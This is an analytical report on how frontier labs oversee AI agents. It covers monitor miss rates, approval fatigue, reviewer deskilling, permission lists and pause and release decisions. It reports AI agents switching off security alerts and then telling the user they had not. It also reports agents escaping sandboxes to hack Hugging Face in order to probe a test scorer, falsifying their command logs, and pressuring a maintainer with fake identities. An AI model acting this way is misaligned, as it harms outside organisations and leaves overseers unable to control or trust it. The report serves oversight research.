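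These figures do show that monitoring happens on a large scale and that people have a manageable number of cases to review. An investigator who spent two hours on each case could review twenty a week, so fifty would occupy two or three people. If Anthropic publishes the same figures regularly, a sudden jump in blocked actions would also be worth investigating.

But the rates cannot show how often agents misbehave, because they depend on how much the monitor misses. Assuming all 21,000 blocks were correct, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions would have missed about 2,300 in August, while one that catches 10% would have missed about 190,000. The published rate would be one in 47,000 in both cases. Some of the blocks were probably false alarms, which makes the true number of harmful actions even harder to infer.

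Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the variables that Anthropic uses to assess its monitoring: coverage, latency (how long a check takes) and escalation rate, none of which measures the share of problems that the monitoring misses. The company says that individual agents seldom misbehave but that the consequences of a single decision could grow with automation.

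People could estimate the miss rate by reading a random sample of the transcripts that no monitor flagged, but like the audits of AI judges, such a sample is poorly suited to finding rare failures. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand contained a problem they would recognise. Among 50 million transcripts a week, up to 50,000 could still contain such a problem.

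Chan and colleagues suggest testing the monitors more directly. In a copy of the company's systems, researchers would instruct a model to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate evaluation results. They would then report the percentage of attempts the oversight system catches. This requires far fewer cases because the researchers know where the bad behaviour is. It does not measure how often a model would try such things unprompted, and a model instructed to misbehave may do so less skilfully, or more obviously, than one acting for its own reasons.

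Coverage also varies within a company. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed only a sample of some traffic outside its main platform, and that traffic included the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models reached real systems without permission. A figure of 100% for the main platform can therefore be accurate while serious incidents happen elsewhere. Outside reviewers also found gaps in what the monitors covered and delays before people looked at cases.

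### Whether reading less can be better oversight

Defenders of automated oversight can reply that having people read everything should not be the goal. At one second per decision, Anthropic would have needed about 1,650 full-time staff to look at August's billion decisions, and those staff would have understood almost none of what they saw. Managers of large organisations have always relied on samples, audits and records. Agents make all of these easier, because a company can log everything they do and have another model read all of it.

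In the code example, suppose an AI reviewer ranks the 800 changes by risk, and 32 of the 40 defects fall among the 100 riskiest. The team reads those 100 carefully and catches about 26 defects, so about 14 escape. If the team spent the same hours on 100 changes chosen at random, about 36 would escape. If the ranking is poor and only ten of the defects fall among the top 100, about 32 escape, which is still slightly better than with a random choice.

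To know which of these cases it is in, the team has to review some of the changes ranked as safe. It could spend 30 hours on the 75 riskiest changes and the other 10 on a random 25 of the rest. Over three months, this would produce more than 300 careful reviews of supposedly safe changes. The random sample will catch fewer defects per hour, so a team under pressure will be tempted to drop it, but without it the team has no independent evidence that the ranking works.

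In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a good sample lets people make good decisions about the process even when they know little about each case. If they see that a certain kind of change often fails, they can ban it, require tests for it or switch to another model. This is real control, and reviewers who skim all 800 changes may have less of it.

The argument is strongest for mistakes that are common and reversible, because a sample finds common faults quickly and engineers can undo a bad code change. The argument is much weaker where a single action could do lasting damage, because a random sample will probably miss that action and a log only helps people reconstruct it afterwards. Preventing that damage requires stopping the action before it happens, which is why Anthropic's monitor works before execution.

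Another weakness of logs is that models can produce misleading accounts of their reasoning, or justify a choice after making it, as Chan and colleagues warn. A complete record of an agent's commands is good evidence of what it did, but the agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why. If another model reads the logs, people still need a way to find out what that model overlooks.

Automated oversight can be better than having people read everything, provided that they know roughly how often it fails and can act on what they learn. Anthropic's published figures show that such oversight exists and is heavily used, but not yet how often it fails.

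### Approval fatigue and lost skill

All of this depends on people paying full attention to the few cases they see, and there is evidence that they often don't. Claude Code used to ask for permission at each turn before acting. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as they saw more of them.

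The 93% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have deserved approval. Suppose 5% were harmful. A careful user could refuse all of those and another 2% that were harmless, and so approve 93%. Another user could reach the same rate by refusing 7% at random, while letting through 93% of the harmful requests. As with the monitor, we don't know how many bad actions got past. Anthropic's observation about falling attention is more worrying, although it concerns users of a product in general and not specifically the people who review its research.

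Anthropic has responded by asking people for approval less often. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a mode that hands many of the approvals to classifiers, which are models that sort actions into safe and unsafe. Duet, an Anthropic assistant that can act while its user is away, asks for approval before it makes payments or deletes information, and refuses some actions, such as trading securities, even with approval. Anthropic told users that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). People should pay more attention when requests are fewer and more serious, but in auto mode the classifiers now determine which actions people never see.

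Attention can recover after a rest or a change of design, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who stop doing the work themselves will lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. Anthropic has published remarks from its staff that suggest how this might begin. One employee had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are individual impressions from May 2026, and neither shows that anyone had become worse at reviewing.

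Experiments give some support to the worry. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with access to AI assigned at random. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer does. But participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who simply handed over the task. Because the trial tested learning, it is better evidence about where future reviewers will come from than about whether experienced ones lose their skill.

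For experienced people, the closest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the fall. Searching an image for a growth is also a narrower task than judging an experiment.

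Companies could guard against both problems by having reviewers do some work without AI, and by planting known defects in what they review to see how many they catch. Reviewers at OpenAI probably still get plenty of practice even without these measures. According to OpenAI, its agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours without help in October, which left more than half for people to rescue, redo or abandon. The agents' rate was 23% in March, so reviewers are already getting less of this practice.

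## Who controls computers, permissions and running jobs

Control over computing infrastructure can limit the harm from a mistake that reviewers miss. An agent can't damage a system it can't reach, and a person who notices trouble late may still be able to stop the job. This control ranges from owning the data centre to ending a single experiment.

| Part of control | What people hold | What agents hold or do |
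|---|---|---|
| Ownership and budget | Companies own or rent the machines, and executives set the spending | Agents can't sign a lease, but they use up money whenever they run |
| Chips and power | People negotiate the supply | Some agents improve chip designs or save computing resources |
| Allocation of compute | Executives and research leads divide it among projects | Agents start experiments and other agents, which use up a project's share |
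| Credentials | Engineers issue the passwords and keys for each system | Agents hold credentials for the systems they work on |
| Network access | Engineers decide what each job can reach | Agents can write code that sets or enforces these limits |
| Starting, changing and stopping jobs | People can stop a job and withdraw an agent's access | Agents launch runs, monitor them and change their settings |

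People have the most control over the items in the top rows of the table, but those rows show little about what happens on the machines on a given day. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously, partly because a large pre-training run takes months of planning and needs reserved hardware. They suggest reporting how much compute goes to each activity, including agents working inside the company, because a shift towards internal agents could be a sign of automation. These reports would show how many chips an evaluation uses, but they would probably look much the same whether its agents were solving their tasks or attacking another company.

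### Agents that repair the machines

Agents have become useful for fixing infrastructure as well as using it. OpenAI says that, anecdotally, they excel at troubleshooting its research systems, whose problems had been holding research back. The decline in office hours and requests for human help, described earlier, fits this account. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI had much more compute by then.

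An agent needs access to do this work. Claude traced the training crashes at Anthropic in hours instead of days, but first the engineer had to give it access to the cluster. Anthropic's account leaves out how broad the access was and which steps, if any, the engineer approved.

Approving every step could have used up much of the time saved. If Claude had tested forty settings and the engineer had taken ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals would have added almost seven hours. Companies therefore have a strong reason to give agents wide access in an emergency, when a wrong change could also do the most damage.

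### Permission lists

Chan and colleagues propose that companies write these choices down in a permission list. For each kind of action, such as changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data, the company would record what level of human approval or review it requires by default, along with important exceptions.

A list for the project on grading intermediate steps might look like this. Here, "approval" means a person agrees before the agent acts, and "review" means a person checks afterwards.

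| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read training logs | Neither | Reading changes nothing, provided the logs contain no passwords |
| Edit experiment code | Review | A person can undo a bad edit |
| Launch a small run (up to 100 chip-hours) | Neither, within a daily limit for the whole project | A failed run wastes little |
| Launch a large run | Approval by the research lead | Nobody can recover the compute |
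| Change the monitor | Approval by security staff outside the project | One mistake could hide later ones |

The project needs a shared limit because small runs add up. If 1,000 agents each launched a 100-chip-hour run without approval, together they would use about as much compute as 1,000 chips running for four days.

Chan and colleagues think companies that use agents for research could fairly easily list what those agents are allowed to do, because they already have to decide this. A detailed list could expose weaknesses in a company's security, but a summary would be less sensitive. They also warn that a list may not match practice, since managers might grant exceptions freely or approve large runs without reading the request. The same permission also calls for less oversight if the agent is very reliable.

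It can also be hard to tell which row an action belongs in. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. In one, dated 3 October, an agent repairing some software switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system disconnected the program from a monitor, then told the user that it hadn't.

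Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Under the sample list, each could have treated its change as a code edit, which needs only a later review. The company would need technical controls to enforce the last row, such as denying agents the credentials to change alerts and raising an alarm when a program stops reporting to its monitor. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable, but does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

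A permission list restrains an agent only as far as the agent's credentials and network access do. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used the internet and worked together without permission to do either.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

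According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up. Some of them found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 joined the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some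 of whom passed work on. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. People had set the original objective, but many agents were working on goals that another agent had given them.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

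Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They also got into an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

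### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Staff may find it easy to discount an alert about hacking when the job is a hacking test.

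On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the software service and caused an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. The rebuild incidentally erased the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board had existed or why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built another board.

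Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. A new alert about activity inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents only on 19 July, and on 20 July they linked those agents to the attack. That link came nine days after the intrusion began, 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

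OpenAI owned or rented the machines, issued the credentials and chose the test, so its formal control was about as complete as possible. Some staff knew about the message board, but that information did not reach the people who decided to restart the evaluations. The people who investigated the board in June did not realize how serious it was. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

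OpenAI is the only source for these dates, because it excluded its own detection and response from METR's investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR's investigators had full access to more than a thousand transcripts but could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that agents had falsified small parts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile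 unless they refer to different records. If METR is right, an agent's command log can't be fully relied on to show which commands the agent ran.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had got into outside organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems (SC Media, *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*). The company found a fourth case of unauthorised access in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

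Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all traced their incidents to test environments that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, so the agents did not have to break out. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm, Irregular, made the mistake. The companies were wrong about what their agents could reach. That problem is more basic than failing to follow what thousands of agents are doing, and it is easier to fix, because an engineer can test whether a sandbox can reach the internet before putting a model in it.

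On 25 September, OpenAI said it was notifying outside parties whose websites or security controls its models might have affected, and it later put the number at more than 100. Some agents had used exposed credentials, and some had altered public wiki pages to leave messages for each other. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial, so the figure is not a count of breaches, but it does suggest how much activity the companies had yet to explain.

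Outsiders found some of the activity first. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, found that AI agents had tried and apparently failed to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce told the government on 28 September. It said the attempts resembled other activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute them to the company. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. A company may know about an incident well before disclosing it, so the time between the two is only an upper limit on how long anyone took to notice.

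Owning the machines did help the companies investigate afterwards. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour, and Anthropic's October disclosures came from its own reviews. No outsider could have done the same without the companies' logs. But reconstructing an attack in September comes too late to help an organisation whose systems an agent entered in July.

### Stopping the jobs

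Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they could still stop it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents were using for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked all ExploitGym runs that day.

They then temporarily shut down the container service, which gives each training or evaluation job its own isolated environment. When the service came back, every job had to run in a stronger sandbox. At first, no job could connect to outside networks, and OpenAI removed the software service that the agents had exploited. The shutdown also disrupted other research. Reinforcement learning used far less compute while teams adapted to the new restrictions, and OpenAI separately paused some training for two weeks.

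This is good evidence that people had kept the power to stop jobs, but they used it too late to help Hugging Face. The attack had died down by 13 July, after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. METR does not know why those runs ended. The activity OpenAI's staff stopped a week later was mostly on the company's own systems.

The stop was also less complete than it first appeared. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the family of research models involved. Two days later, OpenAI halted all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. A company can stop every copy of a model only if it knows where all the copies are.

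Ending a job does not remove what the agent left behind, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the internal software service. Anyone with administrator access may also be able to restart stopped jobs or lock other people out. OpenAI's staff regained control in July, but METR's findings suggest that those agents were mostly trying to get a passing grade. It would be harder to regain control from agents that were trying to keep running.

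OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once and to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. Its new response plan will specify who can pause a job, isolate a system or approve its return.

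If these targets had been met in July, a pause would have come about an hour after the first serious alert. The agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters, so an hour might have been fast enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would work in a new one. The October cases add another difficulty, because staff can't respond to an alert that an agent has turned off.

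Instructions are a poor substitute for control over the machines, because cutting off an agent's network access or ending its job does not depend on its cooperation. On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute over the summer. The model's task was to break into a simulated network. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

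Stopping a job frees its chips for other work. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI's staff had stopped particular jobs, but AI development as a whole continued at nearly the same scale. OpenAI says this pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to models without the new restrictions.

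## Who decides to scale, pause or release a model

Engineers can end a job within minutes once they know something is wrong with it, but a company takes much longer to decide whether a model should keep training or be released to the public. The executives who decide rely mostly on test results and summaries prepared by other people or agents. In one such case, which OpenAI has described in unusual detail, the company restricted GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and released it in September.

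### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI had published the relevant threshold more than a year earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves thresholds for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualified were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

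Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tried it on a hardened browser, where it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

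The experts' findings covered one browser and one operating system, but part of the definition requires "many" critical systems, so somebody had to judge whether that met the definition. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, based on preliminary evidence, and declared it Critical on 1 September.

The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release the model. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would get past the model's refusals within 20 attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915^20). OpenAI therefore adds classifiers to detect misuse and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

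It also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when its assigned task was very hard, as the agents had in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch post of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48% for what appears to be the same test. Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of being tested, which makes its lack of attempts less reassuring.

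OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had written down, at least roughly, what made a model dangerous, but *Path to Astra* gives no minimum refusal rate for release. Whoever made the decision had to judge whether the rate was high enough.

Astra was released in stages. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, paying users were to follow within days, and only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced cyber abilities. Staging lets a company learn from a few users before it has many. The company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though this doesn't undo attacks that users have already carried out.

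### Who recommends, decides and overrules

*Path to Astra* uses "we" throughout and names no person or committee that made these decisions. Under the full Preparedness Framework of 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board can review and reverse that decision.

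Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before the February 2026 rewrite gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, but they did not have to ask for approval. Directors who disagreed could still use their ordinary powers over the chief executive.

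The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the company releases the model. Of the three arrangements, OpenAI's has the most explicit power to overrule.

A board's power to reverse a decision depends on what its directors know. Aghion and Tirole's model applies to directors even more than to code reviewers, because directors have less time and are further from the work. If the advisory group's recommendation and the executives' decision both rest on one summary of the tests, directors who read that summary have no independent basis for disagreeing. They would have one if they could hear directly from a dissenting employee or an outside evaluator who had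 tested the model.

### AI's part in the decision

AI supplies some of the evidence used before anyone approves a decision to scale, pause or release a model. OpenAI uses automated attackers to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It also uses AI monitors to flag activity in a training run for human review. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

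Agents also helped to establish that training could safely restart after OpenAI paused it in September. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, and was also reassured that the agents had not found a route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

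How much comfort a failed search should give depends on the searcher. Suppose there is an even chance that a serious flaw remains, and the agents would find it 80% of the time if it were there. After they find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the agents would find such a flaw only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. The person who approves the restart therefore needs to know how often the agents find such flaws, which OpenAI could measure by planting some. Agents are well suited to the job in one respect, because a model of similar ability in the sandbox is more likely to miss the same flaws they do. A more capable successor might still find them.

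Chan and colleagues propose a survey to collect data on AI's role in high-stakes decisions about a company's research agenda, training runs and deployments. After each decision, the company would ask the people involved how they had used AI. They suggest the survey could also ask how closely people had overseen AI's contribution. They consider this one of the most feasible ways for a company to start tracking oversight, and a promising candidate for confidential reports to governments. Companies would first have to agree on which decisions count as high-stakes.

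For a release like Astra's, the survey might ask whether the executive read any test transcripts or only a summary, who or what drafted the summary, and whether anyone argued against release. But people can report only what they know, and a director may not know that an agent drafted the memo a colleague sent her. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the survey results alongside their count of defects in AI-generated work, because a rise in both would be a serious concern.

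Neither OpenAI's September post on research acceleration nor the measurements Anthropic published that month include a survey of this kind. OpenAI's November account of who had the main ideas behind its models comes closest, but it covers research contributions, not decisions to scale up or release a model. The claim that people make those decisions therefore still rests on the companies' word, and there is no data on how much of the reasoning behind them came from AI.

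### Models at work before their release

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, the model may already have helped to build the next one. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model in whose training earlier models "played a substantial role". Withholding a model from the public does not remove any training code it wrote for its successor or any grades it gave the successor's answers.

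Some models never reach a release decision, including the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The company running the model regarded everything it was doing as internal testing.

The thresholds also fitted that case poorly. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) as research categories, meaning risks it was still studying and did not yet consider ready for High and Critical levels. An agent could therefore get around its restrictions, which was something the company worried about, without approaching a threshold that required a decision. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A model can also do much useful research on its successor without reaching the fivefold acceleration that is one marker of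 the Critical level for self-improvement.

OpenAI's monitoring was similarly limited before the incident. It concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which the company considered its riskiest work, and did not cover all training and inference with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference it covers, so extending oversight to internal work takes resources from research.

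Google DeepMind addressed part of the problem in its September 2025 framework, which extended safety cases to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its capability levels for machine-learning research. Reviewers would have to consider how such a model might affect the company's own research before staff used it widely.

Companies have a good reason to use a model internally before they release it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks from real work are harder to dismiss as artificial than purpose-built tests. A rule against all internal use before release would leave companies without this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, so it is more useful to ask what a model may access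 during internal use and who reviews that permission.

### What OpenAI's pauses stopped

OpenAI's decisions between July and November show that people could still stop or delay work the company wanted to do. Each decision also let a lot of work continue.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the July incident | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller training runs, other research and products | The largest frontier run restarted on 28 August, with some smaller runs still on hold on 1 September |
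| Restrictions on Astra, 7 August | Astra work outside more secure environments | Work on other models | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| September pause | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Tests of the company's defences | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The release planned for October | Work on the same base model | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

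OpenAI began its July response by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then considered each workload separately before letting it resume. Astra, the main subject of the later restrictions, kept running during the pause, but most of its computing between 20 July and 6 August went instead to testing safety and security improvements.

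OpenAI said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to the largest training run probably cost far more, and OpenAI accepted it although no law required it to.

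The August restrictions on Astra slowed that model more than they slowed OpenAI. As the previous section described, chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2% in a week while other models gained 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Those percentages also reveal the relative size of the two groups. If Astra-class models had *A* chips beforehand and other models had *O*, then

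0.172*O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592*A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. The unreplaced part of the Astra cut was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.09*A*, out of a total of 3.9*A*. Reinforcement learning as a whole therefore lost only about 2% of its chips. In OpenAI's view, discussions about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute goes instead. A company that wanted to slow its research as a whole would have to limit the total.

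The September pause was wider and covered training and internal use of the company's most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders who had heard about the pause did not know it was over.

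Two-week pauses probably do little to slow AI progress at a company that can catch up quickly. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI launched its predecessor, and *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that if OpenAI can train most of such a successor within a week, these pauses "are not going to end up meaning very much". But OpenAI stopped mainly to repair its research environments, and for that purpose the condition for restarting matters more than the length of the pause. A brief pause was enough if the repairs worked, but if they didn't, even a three-month pause would only have postponed the next incident.

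In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal accepts the subordinate's proposal. OpenAI's half-hour rule for serious alerts, described in the previous section, also changes this default, because uninformed staff are supposed to stop the work. The rule gives people more control in the cases they understand least, but it applies only after a monitor has raised an alert.

### The cancelled release

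The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety judgement overriding a commercial plan. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and reporting. For example, it would use outside tools and services to finish a task without asking permission.

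Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the deceptive behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to reward better conduct. OpenAI also went ahead with a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports much better test results for this model than for its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, with attempts to get around a warning falling from 64.4% to 23.5%. The cancellation therefore applied to one model rather than the whole generation, which is reasonable if the fault was specific to that model.

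It is harder to tell what the standard was. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

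Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, yet a decline in reporting did not stop it from releasing the other model. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or the new safeguards may make up for the difference. But OpenAI compared the released model with GPT-6 Astra. An outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores and the level OpenAI requires to check whether the company applied the same standard to the shelved and released models.

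### Competition and the dropped pledge

A developer that pauses gives its competitors time. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

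Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may leave the frontier to others who take fewer precautions. This could be true, and a promise that a company expects to break in a crisis gives little protection. But the new condition keeps the commitment for a company with a long lead, which can pause more easily, and removes it in a close race, where it would matter most. Nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

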